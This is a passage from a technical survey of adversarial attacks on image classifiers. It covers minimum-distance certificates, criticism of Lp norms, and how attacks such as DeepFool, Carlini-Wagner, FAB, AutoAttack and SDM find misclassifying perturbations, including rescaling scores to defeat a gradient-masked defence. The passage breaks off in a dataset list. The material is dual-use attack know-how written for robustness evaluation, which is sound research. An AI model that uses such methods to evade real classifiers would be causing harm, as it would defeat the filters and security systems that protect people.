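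### A lower bound from the scores

A basic certificate uses a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let g(x') = Z_y(x') − Z_k(x') be the source class's lead over class k. Suppose that L_k is a Lipschitz constant for g, meaning that g never differs between two inputs by more than L_k times the distance between them. Where class k has caught up with y, g is zero or less, so it has fallen by at least its starting value. This gives L_k·‖δ‖ ≥ g(x), or

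‖δ‖ ≥ (Z_y(x) − Z_k(x)) / L_k

An untargeted attack needs at least one class to catch up, and a targeted attack needs class t to do so. The two bounds are therefore

- d_u(x) ≥ min over k ≠ y of (Z_y(x) − Z_k(x)) / L_k
- d_t(x) ≥ (Z_y(x) − Z_t(x)) / L_t

Weng and colleagues prove both. For smooth scores, L_k can be the largest dual norm of the gradient of g, which connects this argument to Hein and Andriushchenko's bound. Weng and colleagues' proof also covers ReLU networks, whose scores have corners where no gradient exists. If the Lipschitz constant is valid only within a distance R of x, the guaranteed distance is the smaller of R and the formula's value.

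The targeted bound compares t only with y, so at best it gives the distance to their pairwise surface. We can strengthen it by using the fact that t has to catch up with every class. If L_kt is a Lipschitz constant for Z_k − Z_t, then

d_t(x) ≥ max over k ≠ t of (Z_k(x) − Z_t(x)) / L_kt

In the example with a fourth class D, whose score is 3·x1 − 4, comparing D with A at the origin gives a lower bound of 4/3 ≈ 1.33 on the distance to D's region. Comparing D with B gives 3/1 = 3, which is the true distance. For target C, the strongest L2 bound is 1.41, below the true distance of 1.58, because the nearest point is a corner where C's score must tie with those of two other classes.

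A good local Lipschitz constant is hard to find for a deep network. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score estimates one from gradients at random points near x. It works on large ImageNet networks, but it is not a certificate, because the score may exceed the true distance if the estimated constant is too low.

Exact verification is hard even for networks made of linear pieces. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies others. If we fix which units are on and off, the network becomes linear, and a linear programme can settle the question for that combination. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or require much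 more computation, and that a wide gap remains between certificates and attacks.

### Norms and human perception

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because a slight shift or rotation changes almost every pixel. In their two examples, a network labels a dog "cat" and a horse "truck" after such a change. Each altered image looks much like its original, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values differ, and the L∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. A minimum-norm attack will normally miss such changes because their Lp norms are so large.

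To show that a small distance is not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. For L0, a researcher made the images meant to fool people by hand in an image editor. For L2 and L∞, a program made them by lowering SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity.

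| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Correct on unaltered images | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These results may not carry over to current tests, which usually allow smaller perturbations. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the standard CIFAR-10 budget that Scionis and colleagues use, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times their standard budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be fooled at lower limits, although lower limits could also exclude some real attacks. They asked people only what the images showed, so they did not measure whether people could tell the images had been altered.

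A better measure is hard to find. SSIM scored two pictures of different animals at 0.89 out of 1, but the horse and its rotated copy at only 0.36. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accepts that norms are imperfect models of perception but defends them because they make the attacker's limits mathematically explicit. Goodfellow also values norms because they are convenient to study.

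The objection that the norm is a poor measure of perception weakens claims of robustness more than demonstrations of failure. If an attack finds a perturbation too small for people to see, the classifier has clearly made a mistake, even if the norm matches perception poorly in other cases. But a large minimum distance rules out only adversarial changes that are small in that norm. A slight rotation can be large in the norm and may still fool the classifier.

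### Attackers who do not need a small change

Gilmer and colleagues also object that real attackers are rarely restricted to making a small change to an input that someone else chose. They sort attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | no compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated boxing match, altered to evade a copyright filter |
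| Any input that does not look or sound suspicious | an advertisement containing a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input with the required content or function | spam or malware |
| Any input at all | a fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Viewers of the pirated match will tolerate cropping or a thick border, so the smallest change has no special value. Spammers can write a new message instead of altering an old one. Even in the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign, the attacker could more simply knock the sign over. An attacker who may submit anything needs only some input in the region, and finding one, which seemed trivial for cat photographs, is the real problem.

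In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier misclassifies an ordinary input. A misclassified ordinary input has a minimum distance of 0. Many defences that increase the minimum distances of other inputs also make the classifier misclassify more ordinary inputs, so this attack becomes more likely to succeed.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He points out that an ordinary test set may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives, and that attackers can exploit even rare errors if they are easy to find and repeat. How much ordinary accuracy to give up depends on how often attackers are present. One defence, ALP, justified the lost accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and stayed within the tested L∞ budget.

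Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness to small perturbations protects against a less restricted attacker. They took the best MNIST defence of the time, designed for L∞ perturbations up to 0.3, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left the digits readable. Drawing a random line across the image also worked well, taking a median of six attempts. These changes were large in every norm, so the results do not contradict the network's measured robustness, but they show that it covers few of the changes an attacker could make.

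Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-perturbation problem as an easily evaluated toy problem, not a realistic one, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions worked mainly by training directly on the norm being tested and did not seem to transfer to other kinds of attack. Minimum distances remain useful for studying how networks behave, which was the purpose of the 2013 work, but they don't measure security against an attacker with other options.

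### The case for norms in 2025 and 2026

The main recent argument for norms is that they are measurable. Schwinn and colleagues describe Lp limits as "tractable but incomplete" and contrast them with research on language models, which has no agreed definition of success and often sets no comparable limit. With a norm and a budget, different researchers can test the same claim. They can also run the check that Carlini and colleagues recommend, in which the attack has an unlimited budget. In early 2025, automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limit, so a failed attack was weak evidence of robustness. Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying simpler problems with measurable goals alongside broader assessments.

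Rando and colleagues also call robustness to small perturbations a toy problem, but they note that progress was slow even on it, and they argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls the Lp approach a natural starting point but proposes moving beyond it. A perturbation has the same norm whichever image it alters, and the norm does not reflect whether the perturbation's direction changes what that image shows. The paper also notes that progress on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy under Lp budgets, has levelled off in recent years.

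Scionis and colleagues still use norms but reject testing only one norm at one budget. They measure the whole curve of robustness against budget under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Their method needs only a distance for each image, so they expect it to work with other kinds of change, such as patches. For now it uses only attacks that follow the network's gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of defences that hide those gradients.

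Their results give some support to both sides of the debate. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under L∞ came 13th, 14th and 16th out of 20 under L0, L1 and L2, so resistance to one kind of small change may not extend even to other kinds of small change. On ImageNet, however, three of the ten networks ranked in the top four under every norm.

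## How the nearest adversarial point is computed

Exact search for the nearest adversarial point is too slow for large networks, so researchers use attacks that improve a perturbation step by step. The size of the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true distance, so a better attack finds a smaller perturbation. The main methods differ in which region they step towards and in how they can end up far from that region's nearest point.

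### A penalty and a line search

The oldest of these methods for deep networks is Szegedy and colleagues' penalty method, which aims at one chosen label. It minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the cross-entropy loss for that label. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, in a version that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner describe the attack as repeating this minimization with different weights, chosen by bisection or a similar line search, and keeping the closest image that gets the target label.

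The repetition makes the attack slow, and cross-entropy can miss the nearest point even with linear scores.

### Repeated linear approximation

DeepFool aims at any wrong label. With linear scores, one division per wrong label finds the nearest boundary point, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the network as linear around the current image and repeat:

1. Compute the score and gradient of every class at the current image.
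2. For each wrong class, divide the source class's lead by the norm of the difference between the two gradients. The smallest result identifies the closest surface in the linear approximation.
3. Move to the nearest point of that surface.
4. If the label has not changed, start again from the new image.

The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, which is why DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

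When decision boundaries are curved, DeepFool can find a perturbation that is longer than necessary. Suppose that class A always scores 0, class B scores x1 + x2 + x2² − 1, and the attack starts at (0, 0). B scores −1 there and its gradient is (1, 1), so DeepFool moves to (0.5, 0.5). B now scores 0.25, so the search stops at an L2 distance of 0.707, before the 2% overshoot. The nearest boundary point is (0.25, 0.5), at a distance of 0.559. DeepFool misses it because it stops at the first wrong label and its steps don't pull the search back towards the original image.

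Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. But it was faster than the penalty method and found slightly smaller perturbations. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's L2 norm, and the time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues' method | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
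| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 0.25 in over 4 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.024 in over 50 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 in 0.8 s | no result | 0.047 in 0.08 s |

The fast gradient sign method is at a disadvantage here, because its inventors designed it for speed and for the L∞ norm.

Later attacks showed how far DeepFool can be from the minimum. Croce and Hein tested it on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 budgets each. Robust accuracy under DeepFool was on average 20.7 percentage points higher than under the best attack in each case, and 91.4 points higher in one case.

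### Seven penalties compared

Carlini and Wagner returned to using a penalty and a chosen target, and tested which penalty works best. They minimized ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where the penalty f is meant to be zero or less exactly when the network outputs the target t. In the table, M is the targeted margin (the highest other score minus Z_t), F_t is the softmax probability of t, and M_F is the margin computed from probabilities instead of scores. Softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth version of max(0, u). The figures are for MNIST digits with random targets, and each average covers only successful attacks.

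| Penalty | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy loss | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2: max(0, M_F) | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3: softplus(M_F) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4: max(0, 0.5 − F_t) | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5: a logarithm of F_t | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6: max(0, M) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7: softplus(M) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The average for f2 is misleadingly low because it leaves out the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones. Among the penalties that always succeeded, f6 gave the shortest perturbations and cross-entropy gave the longest, 25% longer than those from f6. For the hardest target of each image, the average length was 6.03 for f6 and 7.76 for cross-entropy, while f2 succeeded only 18% of the time. Earlier papers had suggested cross-entropy more often than any other penalty.

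Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of f1 and f4 to the constant c. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and hardly changes, so c has to be very large for any step to lower the total loss. Near the boundary, the probability changes quickly. The penalty, weighted by the same c, then outweighs the distance term, and the optimizer moves in whichever direction reduces the penalty fastest. The average gradient of f1 was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original images and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial examples, and the average c for f4 was a million.

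This account fits f4 well, but it does not fit the target's cross-entropy, −log F_t, because the logarithm cancels the flattening. When the source class has nearly all the probability, the gradient of −log F_t is almost exactly that of Z_y − Z_t, which is not small. The cross-entropy of the source label has a tiny gradient there. It is unclear from the paper which of the two the experiment used, since the printed formula for f1 has a minus sign that would push the image away from the target. (The printed f5 is also wrong, because it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.) This doesn't change the measured ranking, but it makes the reason for cross-entropy's place in it less certain.

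Another problem with f4 is that it reaches zero only when the target has a probability of at least 50%. With three or more classes, a label can be the most probable with less than that. At the corner of C's region in the three-class example, each class has a probability of one third, so f4 would push the input further into the region.

The final L2 attack uses f6 and a squared distance. The penalty disappears only inside R_t. Three details matter in practice:

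- **The constant.** Twenty rounds of binary search look for the smallest c that succeeds. This choice came within 5% of the best result over all tested values of c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.
- **The pixel range.** The optimizer works on a new variable w, with each pixel equal to (tanh(w) + 1)/2. Every value of w then gives a valid pixel.
- **Rounding.** Conversion to 8 bits can undo a very small perturbation. If it does, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

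Replacing max(0, M) with max(M, −κ), where κ is another constant, makes the optimizer continue until t leads by κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the minimum-norm attack.

The attack is slow, taking up to 10,000 optimizer steps for each value of c, and it can stop at a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner reduce that risk by starting from several random points near the image. In Croce and Hein's L2 tests, the attack was much better than DeepFool on average, but in one case it gave a robust accuracy 65.4 points higher than the best attack did.

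### Projection onto the region of a chosen label

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that DeepFool cannot produce a chosen label. An obvious adaptation is to project at each iteration onto the surface where the target class and the current highest-scoring class have equal scores.

In the three-class example, with target C and starting point (0, 0), the computation takes two steps. A scores highest at the start and leads C by 2. C's score rises fastest relative to A's in the direction (1, 1), and the nearest point where the two tie is (1, 1). Both score 0 there, but B scores 1, so the point is labeled B. That would be enough for an untargeted attack, but this attack needs the label C.

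B now leads C by 1, and C rises fastest relative to B in the direction (−1, 1). Moving by half this vector closes the gap and reaches (0.5, 1.5), the corner of C's region and its nearest point.

The method finds the minimum only because (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular. Moving along (−1, 1) leaves x1 + x2 unchanged, so the second step preserves the tie with A.

Changing C's score to x1 + 2·x2 − 5 removes this advantage. The directions are then (1, 2) against A and (−1, 2) against B. Projection reaches (1, 2), where B scores highest, and then (0.8, 2.4), where B and C tie and A is behind. The attack has succeeded at a distance of 2.53, but the corner at (0.5, 2.25) is only 2.30 away. The second step also raised C relative to A, which made part of the first step unnecessary, and the method cannot undo that part. If the directions had been more than 90° apart, the second step would have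 put C behind A again and the search would have zigzagged. A quadratic programme that includes both inequalities finds the right corner in either case.

### Staying close to the original image

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) corrects the main faults of DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it aims at any wrong label and projects onto the closest decision boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier. But FAB projects both the current image and the original onto that boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the original's projection has a weight of at most 0.1 because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current image.

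FAB also continues after it finds a wrong label. It moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image, resumes the search, and keeps the closest adversarial point found. At the end, it searches the line between that point and the original for a closer point where two classes tie. Its projections satisfy the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool projects without the limits and then clips the pixels, which can move the image off the surface it was projected onto.

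The curved example shows why these changes help. DeepFool stopped at (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707 from the origin. Moving back towards the origin reaches a tie at about (0.414, 0.414), at a distance of 0.586. Projecting the origin onto a new linear approximation of the boundary at that point gives (0.270, 0.493). This point already has label B and is 0.562 from the origin, compared with the true minimum of 0.559. FAB would need more steps because it gives the projection of the original point less weight than this example does.

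Croce and Hein compared FAB with projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common fixed-budget attack. PGD repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. The table shows average robust accuracy over several networks and budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Both attacks used the same number of restarts.

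| Images | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | FAB | 29.5% | 35.6% | 45.5% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | PGD | 49.5% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| Restricted ImageNet | FAB | 38.1% | 33.2% | 27.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | PGD | 40.6% | 31.8% | 26.9% |

PGD also needs a separate run for each budget, while FAB needs only one.

FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes no label, but it can push the softmax probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. With a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy under PGD was 90.2%. After they divided the scores by a million, this fell to 12.9%, or 2.5% with larger steps. Under FAB, robust accuracy was 0.3% without any adjustment.

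### Changing the budget during the search

Another way to find the minimum is to run a fixed-budget attack and adjust the budget along the way. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) does this for all four usual norms. According to Scionis and colleagues, it shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful norm after each success and increases it after each failure. In an untargeted attack on the three-class example, FMN shrinks a budget of 1, which succeeds, and increases a budget of 0.4, which fails, so the budget settles around the true distance of 0.5.

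Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which works only under L2, also controls the perturbation's length separately from its direction. Scionis and colleagues applied FMN's rule to Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. Their method, APGD_min, starts from the distance that a linear approximation predicts.

The L0 norm needs different methods because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner run their L2 attack repeatedly, each time holding more of the least important pixels at their original values, until changing the remaining pixels no longer produces an adversarial example. σ-zero, a recent attack designed for L0, receives the largest share of the L0 search in Scionis and colleagues' tests.

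### Aiming at one label to find any wrong label

Many evaluations of untargeted robustness now run targeted attacks toward one wrong label after another, because a single untargeted attack can get stuck. Scionis and colleagues state explicitly that the target only guides the search and that any wrong label counts as a success.

Such a run gives an upper limit on d_u but no definite information about d_t. In the three-class example, a run for C counts as a success if it stops at (1, 1), which has label B. A final search along the line to the origin finds the tie between A and B at (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707. That is less than half the distance to C's region but more than the true d_u of 0.5, so a run for B would do better.

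AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), consists of four attacks, two of which are targeted. They are untargeted APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a targeted loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. Each targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. This covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet, so the label with the nearest region may be missed there.

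The targeted version of FAB projects only onto the surface between the source and target classes, so it needs the gradient of just one score difference at each step. The untargeted version needs the gradients of all the scores, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

#### The targeted loss

AutoAttack's targeted loss is a ratio of score differences. Let Z₁ ≥ Z₂ ≥ Z₃ ≥ Z₄ be the four highest scores at x', whichever classes they belong to. APGD maximizes

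targeted loss = −(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₁ − (Z₃ + Z₄)/2)

The numerator rewards raising t's score relative to y's. Because the loss is a ratio of score differences, multiplying all the scores by 10, or adding 10 to them all, leaves it unchanged. This avoids the problem that scaling causes for cross-entropy.

The loss needs at least four classes because it uses the fourth-highest score. AutoAttack's untargeted version divides by Z₁ − Z₃ and needs only three. That denominator would not work for a targeted attack, as the three-class example with the extra class D shows. At (0, 0), the scores of A, B, C and D are 0, −1, −2 and −4. With target C, the numerator is −2 and Z₁ − Z₃ is 2, so the ratio is −1. At (0, 0.5), C's score has risen to −1.5, but the ratio is still −1 because C is the third-highest class. The ratio therefore gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. With the targeted denominator,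 the loss rises from −0.67 to −0.55.

#### What the targeted runs add

Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted versions of the APGD and FAB attacks on published defences, using five random starts for the untargeted versions and nine targets for the targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD for 35 of 36 networks. The difference was usually one to four percentage points, but for one CIFAR-10 network it was 12.5 points (48.4% untargeted, 35.9% targeted). Targeted FAB gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted FAB for 29 of 32 networks, mostly by less than one point.

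On MNIST, by contrast, targeted APGD did worse than the untargeted version on six of nine networks and targeted FAB did worse on eight, although mostly by less than two points. The targeted versions were also given nine runs and the untargeted ones only five, so extra attempts may account for some of the targeted versions' advantage elsewhere, but the large gaps are harder to explain that way.

### Results from 2026

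Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks for each norm. They ran seven algorithms on 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with random restarts and with targeted runs for the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. They then repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack most improved the combined result per query (one forward or backward pass through the network). They tested the sets on 13 other networks.

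The table compares the largest sets, which use 12,000 queries per image, to AutoAttack on those 13 networks. The second column covers the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, and the third and fourth cover only the standard budget.

| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard budget | Average change in robust accuracy | Queries for targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
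| L0 | no AutoAttack result | no AutoAttack result | – | 43% |
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points | 0% |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points | 39% |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points | 1% |

The results are strongest under L2, where even the smallest set, with 4,000 queries, matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 networks. For one ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest set. Under L∞, the focus of most defences and attacks, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the standard budget. Comparing whole curves somewhat favours the new sets, because Scionis and colleagues chose them to do well on that measure.

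Targeted runs have more mixed results in the last column than in the AutoAttack comparison. None of the 4,000-query sets includes a targeted run, and the L0 and L2 sets include them only at larger budgets, after the most productive untargeted runs and restarts. Under L1 and L∞, restarts were almost always a better use of computation than targeted runs. This does not contradict the AutoAttack results, because Scionis and colleagues measured what a targeted run adds to a varied set of attacks, not whether it beats an untargeted run of the same attack.

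*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improves the untargeted fixed-budget attack instead. It starts from another weakness of cross-entropy, which is that lowering the correct label's probability does not guarantee that another label overtakes it. In one example, PGD lowered the correct label's probability to 30% but failed, because the remaining 70% was spread over nine labels, none above 20%. Another attack on the same image left the correct label at 35% but succeeded, because one wrong label reached 57%. The failed attack had the higher loss. Such cases made up 1.5–3% of images.

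SDM (Sequential Difference Maximization) begins by lowering the correct label's probability. In later stages, it maximizes the difference between the most probable wrong label and the correct one, while lowering the probability of the second most probable label, then the third, and so on. The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet-34 network misclassified under attack, averaged over four robust training methods. "C&W" is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Liu and colleagues restricted to the same budget.

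| Norm and budget | Images | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| L∞, 8/255 | Mini-ImageNet | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| L2, 1.0 | all three | 68.5 | 57.5 | 69.3 | 74.7 |

Under L∞, C&W gains about three points over PGD, which suggests that much of SDM's advantage comes from comparing the correct label with the highest-scoring wrong label. Liu and colleagues' figures show small exceptions to their claim that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, APGD succeeded on 92.9% of images and SDM on 92.6%.

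SDM nearly matches AutoAttack in much less time. On Swin-L, a large ImageNet network, AutoAttack raised the error rate from 21.4% to 70.5% in about 112 hours on one graphics processor. SDM raised it to 70.3% in about 3 hours. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack strengthened AutoAttack by 0.4 points on average in the CIFAR tests. But SDM is a fixed-budget attack, so measuring a distance with it requires runs at several budgets.

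No single algorithm is best in every setting. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split well-known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the optimizer and the use of random starts, and recombined them into 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Across seven datasets, the ranking of the attacks depended strongly on the data, on whether the network had been trained for robustness, and on the norm and amount of computation allowed.

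### When only the predicted label is visible

An attacker who uses someone else's classifier may see only the predicted label, not scores or gradients. The label alone does not show whether a small change has brought the input closer to the boundary, but the attacker can still measure how far away the boundary is in a given direction.

Let u be a direction of length 1 in the chosen norm, and let O be the untargeted or targeted adversarial region. The distance along the ray from x in direction u is

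g(u) = the infimum of all r > 0 for which x + r·u is in O

If the ray never enters O, g(u) is infinite. Yuan and colleagues use this definition under L∞ for directions that change every input by the same amount, but it applies to any direction and norm. The smallest value of g over all directions is d_u or d_t, depending on the region.

In the three-class example, these are the L2 distances along four rays from (0, 0):

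| Ray passes through | Distance to any wrong label | Distance to label C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | infinite |
| (1, 2) | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| (1, 3) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The ray through (1, 0) is the best one for an untargeted attack but is useless for an attack targeting C. The ray through (1, 3) meets C's region at its corner, which is the point in that region nearest to the input.

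To measure g(u), the attacker needs one point on the ray that is in O, and then runs a binary search between x and that point. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains a crossing into O, which narrows down where the crossing is. If the ray enters O more than once, the search may find a later crossing and overestimate g(u).

The attacker can then change the direction and keep any change that shortens the distance. One query is often enough to test a new direction. If the point at the current best distance along it is in O, then g is no larger in that direction. If the point is not in O, the new direction may still be better, because the ray could have passed through O before reaching that distance. This is a particular risk for a targeted attack, since a ray can enter and leave a narrow target region.

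## How much further away a chosen label lies

A chosen label is never closer than the nearest wrong one, but the definitions don't limit how much further away it can be. In the three-class example, C is about three times as far from the starting point as B. For real networks, researchers have to measure the gap with attacks, which can overestimate both distances. The measured gap is too large if the targeted attack is much weaker than the untargeted one, and too small if the untargeted attack is much weaker.

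### The 2016 baseline

Later work usually starts from Carlini and Wagner's figures. The table gives the average L2 distances their attack found for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target, with a 100% success rate in each case.

| Images | Easiest | Random | Hardest | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
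| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

For ImageNet, the paper's own table calls the first column "untargeted" and the third "least likely", although the text describes them as the easiest and hardest of 100 sampled labels. (The MNIST distances are well below the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 from the same paper's comparison of penalties. The paper doesn't explain this, but the larger figures are roughly the squares of the smaller ones.)

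The ratio is largest for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This is expected because one label is more likely to be close when there are more of them. But the three rows also differ in their images and networks.

The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably too high, because the roughly 20% of test images that the network already misclassifies count as zero in the easiest case. Without them, the easiest-case average would be about 0.21. The ratio for a random target would then fall from 1.9 to roughly 1.6, if random targets are about equally far from correctly classified and misclassified images. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by attacking only correctly classified images.

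The choice of norm affects the gap even more. On ImageNet under L∞, a random label was 1.5 times as far away as the easiest, and the hardest was 2.5 times as far. Under L0, the easiest label required changes to 48 pixels, a random one required 410, and the hardest required 5,200, more than 100 times as many as the easiest.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

A defence could protect better against particular labels than against mistakes in general. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the FMN attack, measured untargeted and targeted distances on several networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The table shows the smallest median distance that any attack in the paper found.

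| Network | L2, any wrong label | L2, chosen label | Ratio | L∞, any wrong label | L∞, chosen label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.41 | 2.27 | 1.6 | 0.134 | 0.201 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.5 | 0.330 | 0.355 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, trained on L2 attacks | 2.50 | 3.19 | 1.3 | 0.226 | 0.271 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.7 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 1.7 |
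| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks with extra data | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.8 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 1.5 |

On MNIST, training on attacks did not raise the ratio under either norm. The network trained on L∞ attacks, whose designers claimed robustness up to 0.3, had the lowest ratio. Half the images had a wrong label within 0.330, and the distance to a chosen label was only slightly larger. A fourth MNIST network, also meant to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3, had median distances of 0.402 to any wrong label and 0.403 to a chosen one. For these two networks, a chosen label seems to be hardly further away than the nearest wrong label.

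The gaps were again wider under the other norms. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, a chosen label was 1.8 to 2.7 times as far away as the nearest wrong label under L1, and 1.9 to 2.9 times as far under L0. Images that the network already misclassifies are included in the medians with a distance of 0, which lowers the untargeted figures a little.

### Targeted risk

An average distance can hide the images that are easiest to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore define risk as the share of inputs that an attacker can move to a label within a budget ε. With m classes, they use three versions:

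- For a source class i and a target class j, the risk is the probability that a random input of class i has a point labelled j within ε. In the notation used here, this is the probability that d_j(x) ≤ ε.
- For a target class j alone, it is the average of those probabilities over the m − 1 possible source classes.
- For the classifier as a whole, it is the average over all m(m − 1) pairs of different classes.

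The averages weight every class equally, however common it is. Suppose the risks for three classes at some budget are as follows.

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |

The risk for target C is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and the overall targeted risk is 2.8/6, or about 0.47. The untargeted risk for class A is at least 0.8, because 80% of its inputs can reach B. It is exactly 0.8 if the inputs that can reach C are all among those that can reach B, and 1 if the two groups don't overlap. So an average targeted risk can be far below the untargeted risk even when one label is within reach of most inputs.

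### A study at four resolutions

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how the gap changes with the size of the image. Earlier comparisons had mostly set small digits against large photographs, so that the subject changed along with the size. They instead shrank the same high-resolution images to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. There were three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
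- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-made images, and the task is to name which of ten image generators made each one.

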